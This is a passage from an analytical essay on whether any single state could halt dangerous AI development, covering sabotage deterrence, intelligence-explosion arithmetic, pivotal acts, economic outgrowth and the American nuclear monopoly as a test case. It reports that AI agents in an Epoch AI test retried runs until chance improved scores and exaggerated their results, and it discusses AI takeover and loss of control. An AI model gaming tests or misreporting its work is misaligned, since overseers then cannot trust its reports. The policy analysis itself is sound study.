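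Even a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. A Chinese leader might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja credit the same ambiguity with protecting the American power grid. It could therefore protect American data centres from sabotage too, and that would undermine MAIM.

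A country with nuclear weapons can still be attacked. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. But the two countries were already at war, whereas bombing a data centre in peacetime would start one. A state can also deter an attack without nuclear weapons. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. It negotiated instead, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

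The United States and China might therefore be able to stop smaller countries' projects by force, separately or together, though neither could safely do the same to the other. Force works best against the rivals furthest behind, but a halt fails as soon as the most advanced rival builds dangerous AI.

### Whether better AI strengthens the attacker

Cyberattacks carry less risk of war than missiles do, and AI is making them much easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected, simulated company network without human help. Unlike in earlier test networks, AISI had not planted a weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed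 every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was there to notice an intrusion and respond. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also cautions that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that they only had to obtain an administrator's credentials. Stopping an AI project would be harder, because the attacker would have to do damage that an alert developer could not quickly reverse.

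*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, also found rapid improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, so AI could favour either attack or defence. The balance between countries is easier to predict, because the country with the best AI will have better tools for both than the country that is falling behind and has the strongest motive for sabotage. Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests fit this pattern. If the gap persists, China's cyber threat to American projects will weaken as its need for that threat grows.

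If leading AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, China would have to rely on missiles to deter the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if it depended on missile threats alone. An American government with much better AI might be able to disrupt Chinese projects at little risk, but that advantage would come from its lead in AI and last only as long as the lead did.

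### Deterrence as an unwritten agreement

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that MAIM can stabilise relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations" if states recognise the position they are in. Sabotage itself does not require a treaty. The United States and Israel bombed Iran without its consent, and a state that merely fears such an attack has not agreed to anything.

Mutual deterrence also requires each government to know what would provoke an attack, to be able to see whether its rival is doing it, and to believe that its own projects will be safe if it holds back. Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence, stressed that a threat works only if it comes with this kind of assurance, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to comply. If two governments keep to a known limit because each expects the other to do the same, they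 have made a bargain, even if it is unwritten.

The measures meant to keep MAIM stable make the bargain more explicit. They include inspections, formal understandings against fortifying data centres and switches that would let states jointly turn AI projects off. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They present deterrence as a way to reach agreements that suspicious governments would otherwise reject. MAIM is more plausible in this role than as a replacement for agreements, and the role makes it a case of the shared restraint in the second premise rather than of one actor's ability to stop everyone else.

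Even the unwritten bargain does not seem to exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, says the United States lacks a clear strategy for deterring attacks on its AI systems, which it calls a significant gap. It recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals American models or attacks the infrastructure behind them. Such a commitment would discourage the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

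Other analysts propose reducing the motive for sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to have less to fear from an adversary's AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. A government that expected to survive losing the AI race would have less reason to attack the leader. But it would still want to know what its rival was building, and without an agreement it would have to rely on spies.

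## Gaining a lead that rivals cannot close

Chip controls, secrecy and sabotage slow rivals down. A leader could instead get so far ahead that it could stop them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Preventing others from building dangerous AI takes less than world domination, because the leader has to find every dangerous project and shut it down at a risk it will accept, but doesn't have to govern anyone.

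The best American models are only about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The argument that such a small lead could become decisive has four steps. First, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Second, the gap between the leader and its followers widens. Third, the leader converts its better AI into military, cyber or economic power. Fourth, it uses that power before rivals can catch up or attack.

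### How a few months could become decades

Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts compared with the time between the first project and the next. In past technology races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the second country usually succeeded a few months to a few years after the first. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time and none would get far ahead. If it took months, either outcome would be possible.

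The leader's advantage in ability can widen even if followers stay the same number of months behind. Suppose followers always match the leader's latest model L months later, and the leader is improving its models s times as fast as it did before AI began to speed up research. The followers are then behind by L × s months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Followers four months behind | Followers one year behind |
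|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 months of progress | 1 year |
| 2 times as fast | 8 months | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 100 times as fast | 33 years | 100 years |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and then to do the same for weapons. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's large army within weeks using technology perhaps 20 to 30 years more advanced. He argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles.

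By the arithmetic above, a four-month lead would equal 20 years of progress at the earlier pace only if the leader were moving 60 times as fast. A one-year lead would require moving 20 times as fast. Both figures are too low if weapons improve more slowly than AI, which seems likely because weapons have to be physically built.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a less deliberate route. The note is about what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. If its builders can control AGI at all, whoever runs their project decides what it will obey. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force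 to keep others from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, whether or not anyone had planned one.

MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, and think it depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Other countries might also act first, by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for chip-making unless the leader gave them the model's weights. A private company is the easiest leader to stop, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A group of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop, but it could exist only by agreement.

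### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the first step comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

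METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is unsure of that figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

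METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable precaution for a company protecting a lead, but it means that outsiders, including other governments, cannot check that evidence. Even people with access to the data can find it hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

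*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase about four to nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

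Kwa (2026), also of METR, approached the question using Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the assessment in much the same way in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), stressing that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go. For algorithms to improve 60 times as fast, researchers would have to get 3,600 times as much done, unless they also had many more chips for experiments.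 The rule is only a simple assumption, and AI systems that chose their experiments better might need fewer experiments.

AI systems working without people do much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated their results. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match its technique.

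The test covered a single technique. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two further cases and argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers miss much of what researchers do. In each case, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results.

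These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and discard false results, while AI does a growing share of the work in between. People can probably get a twofold speed-up that way. A sixtyfold speed-up would leave them no time to check results, so AI would have to do that too. It could soon be able to, since Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and both models they tested already had successors.

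A twofold speed-up turns a four-month lag into eight months of progress at the old pace, which is far short of the advantage seen in the Gulf War. The lag itself has not visibly grown either. Mozilla still put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in September 2026, almost a year after the acceleration began. One reason may be that some advances speed up every developer. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which Chinese developers reproduced within months of o1's release. However, unreleased models could hide a larger lead, and a leader seeking dominance would have good reason not to release its best ones.

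### The pivotal act

A leader might not need lasting dominance if it could stop its rivals with a single operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this a pivotal act, meaning the use of the first sufficiently powerful AI for one large task that keeps anybody else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is an AI that melts every GPU in the world. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he explained that he would not propose this, but that it shows roughly how much power the task would take.

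Melting every GPU would delay all rivals at once, including unknown ones. Prevention requires this, and sabotaging one country's data centres cannot achieve it. But people could make new chips, so unless the AI kept stopping them, the delay would last only the years it took to rebuild the factories.

Yudkowsky himself was pessimistic about the idea, because the builders would have to control a powerful and dangerous system the first time they used it. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

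In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to a laboratory even planning to shut down all the others by force. He argued that such a plan gives the others reason to distrust the laboratory, hurry their own work and perhaps strike first. It also harms the laboratory, because its staff have to get used to the idea of invading other people's property, and outsiders become less willing to work with it on safety. Critch thought that a laboratory with a powerful AI should instead use it to show the public and governments the danger, and let institutions with legitimate authority stop the others.

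His proposal depends on governments responding in time, and supporters of a pivotal act doubt that they will. But his objection applies well before anyone has such an AI, because rivals can react to a plan years before the laboratory could carry it out. Even a plan that would have worked may make the race more dangerous in the meantime.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. AI and robots able to do all kinds of work could change this, because a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output with which to build still more. Larger economies would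 then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

His formula for a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At every moment, output grows at the rate kY, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the formula gives infinite output. No real economy could produce that, so the formula can hold only until physical limits slow growth down.

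Suppose countries A and B neither trade nor copy each other's technology. A begins with 60 units of output and B with 40, and k is 0.001, so A initially grows at 6% a year and B at 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total | Time until A's output next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 3.3 years |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10 months |
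| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 4 months |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 12 days |

Little seems to change for ten years, and then A gets far ahead of B over the next few years. This result depends on A's economy eventually doubling within months or weeks. Davidson thinks both mental work and physical infrastructure could plausibly grow that fast near the limits of technology.

The first difficulty Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would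 give the United States about 70%. A share of one quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, rising from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. However, Britain started from a much smaller share, and its rise took generations. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc is more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest.

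No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave their shares unchanged. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that kept it on course. Recovering from the sudden break would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 11 days if output doubles every week and 19 months if it doubles every year, Davidson's estimate for physical capital just after AGI. So only a leader that had already pulled away would recover quickly.

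Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly why China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century. If all discoveries spread between the two economies in the example above, both would grow at a rate set by their combined output, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. Methods and models leak in many ways, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

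Commerce makes this worse for the leader. An American company whose AI can design better machines will want to sell the AI's services abroad, where most factories and workers are. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in German factories how to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

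Davidson's last objection is that leaving some partners behind sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to begin. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

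He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, acted as one and worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would make that effort in ordinary circumstances. He thinks a group of allies would be most likely to make it, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states, though a small group that had seized power might also try. The leading country or bloc could then make its position permanent by claiming the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

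A single company would find it harder. Davidson supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and machines, and nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to overtake it in that time. If the company's capital doubled only once a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion. In a later note, Davidson wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if an explosion in AI software came first.

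A's growth alone would not stop B from building a dangerous AI. In the example, B's output has tripled by the time A reaches 99% of the total.

### Nuclear deterrents, factories and spies

China and Russia would still have nuclear weapons, whatever their share of world output. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not enable a first strike that reliably destroys a well-prepared country's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against the weapons that survive. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker cannot rehearse the actual strike. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not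 safely invade.

More broadly, Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can currently conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and cites a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason for China to worry about American superintelligence but a poor basis for an American plan, because a president would have to attack a nuclear power with an untested method, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

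Fearon's argument matters less if the leader can disrupt rival AI projects with covert cyberattacks, which do not require disarming anyone.

Sceptics also doubt that discoveries would turn into power quickly enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports their point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Software is quicker, so an intelligence explosion would probably supply the power to launch cyberattacks first. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived, so a leader that needs five years to build its new weapons could lose its lead before they are ready.

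Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI soon enough. He doubts the second claim, and adds that being much stronger is often not enough for a country to impose its will. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have only stone-age technology, have driven off outsiders who tried to establish contact.

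These examples set too high a standard for prevention. American forces overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003. They could not control what followed, but Iraq never built a nuclear bomb. Destroying a large data centre is also easier than governing a hostile population. But a halt lasting decades looks more like an occupation than an air raid, because the leader would have to keep finding hidden projects in countries that resented it.

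### The Manhattan Trap

Trying to get superintelligence first might be a mistake even if it could make one state dominant. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions also imply a danger of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power at home.

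A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the motive for attack that MAIM relies on, and it might hope that a limited strike would not bring a nuclear reply. The leader needs good security to keep its lead, because rivals can keep up if their spies can steal its work. But rivals who cannot steal the work may have no option left except force.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not try to stop the leader, and reject all three. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would not need to race either. The leader might hide how close it was to superintelligence, but a project that needs so many chips, people and power stations is hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

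Their answer about unaware rivals is a good reply to a government that is racing because it fears China. It is a weaker reply to one that wants to prevent dangerous AI everywhere. That government might expect some careless developer to build it by accident, and so have a reason to hurry even while other governments paid no attention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see firm evidence. But METR published its findings about Anthropic, and faster progress would be even harder to ignore. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival's false fear of a disarming strike could cause a war as easily as a justified one.

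A leader could lose control of its AI even if it had no rivals. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise other states keep up with their own projects. Such fast progress also gives researchers the least time to find out whether methods that controlled the last model will control a far stronger one. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely such a loss of control is. A leader could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but a four-month lead allows at most four months for that work.

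If the leader did keep control, a few people in a company, a government project or a security agency would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so a race to protect liberal democracy from China could end democracy in the United States. They also think a secret, hurried project would give voters and courts little chance to prevent a coup.

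MacAskill and Hadshar share this concern. They suggest that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project under temporary rules, so that its members could resist any one government that turned authoritarian. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, because states that fear a world government are more likely to steal the model, neglect safety or attack.

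## A test case: the American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. During those 49 months, the United States also had the world's largest economy and an almost undamaged homeland, while the Soviet Union, its main rival, had lost more than 20 million people in the war. If one state could ever stop another from acquiring a technology, the United States should have been able to do so then.

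### Cornering the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs. He also tried to buy up the world's uranium, which every bomb programme needs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that his staff searched tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. To keep Congress from finding out, Groves moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account. In 1944, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore, and a year later Belgium gave it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo.

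In a secret letter to the secretary of war, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of current uranium output. But he estimated that they held only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that states might develop in ten years or more if they ignored the cost, and that the Soviet Union and Argentina held the rest. He thought the Soviet Union could not use its ore unless it disregarded costs completely.

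Stalin did disregard them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2% uranium, while the high-grade ore available to the United States contained at least 50%. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1945, Soviet teams also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, roughly what Groves considered the minimum for an atomic project. By 1948, the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for industrial production. The shortage had probably slowed the Soviet Union, but a government willing to do whatever it took could work around a 97% monopoly within a few years.

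### Secrecy and espionage

Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs of the British team and Theodore Hall, an American, gave Soviet agents detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Estimates of how much time this espionage saved range from one to five years. The lower figures seem more likely, because Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951.

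The US Army published some of the rest in the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that came out days after Hiroshima. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early attempts to govern the bomb, Groves supported publication, partly to mark out what his scientists could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves cut a passage from the second edition about an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

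Secrecy could not have hidden the most useful fact, that a bomb would work. Soviet scientists learned this from Hiroshima, much as OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed DeepSeek that o1's approach was worth pursuing. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also proposed to give up its monopoly. In March 1946, a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and control every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

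Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version in June. It would have removed the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. It wanted to keep the veto and let each state punish its own violators.

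Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, saw why Moscow would object to Baruch's sequence. The Soviet Union had only two sources of bargaining power, he wrote: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

Even with a better sequence, inspection would have conflicted with security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin was also committed to building a bomb, and American officials wanted to keep theirs because the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than their own. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have succeeded. On 31 December 1946, the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed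 it. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, called the time before any rival could attack with nuclear weapons "our years of opportunity".

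The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also supported threatening war. One listener remembered him arguing in a speech that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, because a later war would be far worse. But in print, Russell more often recommended a threat to make Moscow accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, went further. His 1957 obituary in *Life* quoted him as asking why, if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it should not do so today. But that remark is usually dated to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

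Truman's government declined partly because voters wanted their soldiers home. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was contrary to American principles and believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Above all, bombing Soviet atomic plants would probably have started a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that the Soviet army would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year, and that millions of Soviet citizens and at least hundreds of thousands of people in allied countries would have died. They admit they have no clear source for these figures.

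An ultimatum would have avoided these problems only if Stalin had given in. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more flexible, but found that it did not.

### Few bombs and poor forecasts

Almost no one outside the government knew how small the American arsenal was. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives 2 bombs for 1945 and the later totals in this table. The forecasts of a Soviet bomb are American intelligence estimates that Steury collected.

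| Date of forecast | American bombs that year | Forecast date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | 13 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | 13 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | 50 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | 170 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

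Even these totals exaggerate what the air force could have done. In 1947, according to Battle, the Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers able to carry atomic weapons, and it did not have custody of the bombs. Planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were. In May 1949, a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attacks would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

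The forecasts got worse as analysts did more work on them, mainly because the analysts trusted the uranium monopoly. At the end of 1946, a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for producing uranium metal, and there was enough of it to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. Analysts recognised that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded from prewar surveys that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to run them.

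Other forecasts were further off. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, reports that Groves predicted the Soviet Union would take 20 years to build a bomb and that Truman thought it never would.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up the radioactivity on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The National Security Archive notes that on 20 September, CIA analysts who had not been told about the test issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

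### Whether the United States could have stopped it

Three explanations fit this history, and they have different consequences for the premise that no single actor can stop everyone else.

The United States may have lacked the means to stop the Soviet programme. In 1947 it had 13 bombs, few aircraft to carry them and no reliable list of targets. A successful raid would have delayed the programme, but stopping it permanently would probably have required occupying the country, which Germany had failed to do with more than three million soldiers. If this explanation is correct, the premise that no one actor can stop AI progress elsewhere is very strong, because even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history was not enough.

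But the United States lacked the means partly by choice. It cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years and built only four bombs in 1947. It might have been able to stop the Soviet Union had it stayed on a war footing and accepted millions of deaths. On this view, the premise should be that no single actor can stop the others without sacrificing more than it is willing to. That version is less secure, because a government that feared extinction might sacrifice more than Truman would, and a weapon such as an untraceable cyberattack would require less sacrifice.

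American leaders may also have been unaware that they had to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. If ignorance prevented a strike, the episode offers the premise little support, since a better-informed government might have acted.

Events in 1950 suggest that ignorance was not the main reason the United States held back. By then it knew about the Soviet bomb and had 299 of its own, while the Soviet Union had about five and could hardly reach American cities. Public support for preventive war grew, but Truman rejected it. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and an attack could only have stopped it from building more. Bad forecasts did make waiting look safer than it was, but the best explanation is still that the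 United States lacked the means to attack until about 1948 and was unwilling to accept the consequences afterwards.

Even a successful war against the Soviet Union would not have stopped Britain and France, allies the United States was never likely to bomb, from building nuclear weapons. Congress cut off atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain still tested its own bomb in October 1952, and France followed in 1960.

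### How two superpowers held back the rest

After China's first test in 1964, many governments expected dozens of nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. Other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

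*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015), explains why the treaty needed both superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union had seen how the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, so they colluded, like a cartel, to force reluctant states to comply. They could do this only because most states accepted the bargain voluntarily, which left few to coerce. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

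The American side of this work relied on allies' need for protection. The United States' promise to defend West Germany and South Korea gave them less reason to build a bomb, and it could threaten to withdraw that promise if they tried. In the mid-1970s, Washington used that threat to make South Korea cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Bell and colleagues (2023) also credit American pressure or persuasion with ending the programmes of Sweden and Taiwan.

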